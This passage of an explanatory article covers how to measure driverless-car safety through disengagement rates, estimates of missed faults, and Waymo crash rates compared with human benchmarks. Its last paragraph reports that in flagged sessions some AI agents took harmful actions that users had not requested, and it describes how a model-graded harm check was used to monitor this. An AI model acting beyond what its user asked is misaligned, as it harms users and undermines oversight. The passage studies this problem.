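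The same reviewers can help estimate how many faults the supervisor missed. Suppose the supervisor took over after 120 faults, and a reviewer who watched all the recordings without knowing about the takeovers found 100 faults, 60 of which the supervisor had also caught. If the two notice faults independently, the supervisor catches about 60 percent of them, which implies 200 faults in total and 80 that she missed. But a subtle fault is likely to escape both people, so both true numbers are probably higher. Publishing this estimate beside the disengagement rate would at least make it harder for a company to gain from inattentive supervision.

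To adjust for exposure in the example with quiet and busy roads, the company should apply each year's rates to the same mix of roads. With 90 percent quiet roads in both years, the rate falls from 1.9 to 1.52, correctly showing the improvement of a fifth. Paz and colleagues propose splitting results by type of road and mapping where interventions happen. Sinha and colleagues added data on roads and land use to California's old reports, but the adjustment isn't possible without mileage for each type of road.

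### Crash rates as an alternative

Crash rates avoid most of these difficulties once cars have driven far enough without a supervisor. Nobody has to decide whether a takeover was necessary, and an airbag deployment is easy to define. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers. The last column shows how far a new company's cars would have to drive without such a crash before anyone could be 95 percent confident that they beat the benchmark.

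| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 14 million |

For deaths alone, the distance would be about 275 million miles, using the limit from Zhao and colleagues' calculation. Crash rates can therefore show fairly quickly whether a car is involved in fewer minor-injury crashes than human drivers are, but only a very large fleet can drive enough miles to show that it prevents deaths.

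Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few events, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the low end. The comparison also depends on corrections to the human benchmarks. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and it adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

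An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

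In one study, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both could be right, since the study also counts minor crashes and Waymo's figures include only those with injuries.

Crash rates, like disengagement rates, are subject to Zhao and colleagues' warning about the latest update, because the 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software. Human drivers would have about one serious crash in 5 million miles, so if a new version has driven that far without one, that is weak evidence that it is safe. Crash rates also come too late to help a company decide whether to remove the supervisor in the first place, so it still needs replays, planted faults and reviewers for that decision.

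Software agents have no equivalent of police reports or airbags. Anthropic has tried a substitute, having a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among flagged sessions in which users approved each action themselves, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Among flagged sessions with the automated check, the figure was 2.4 percent. Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may partly reflect different tasks. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these percentages don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, and they leave out any harm the safety systems didn't flag.
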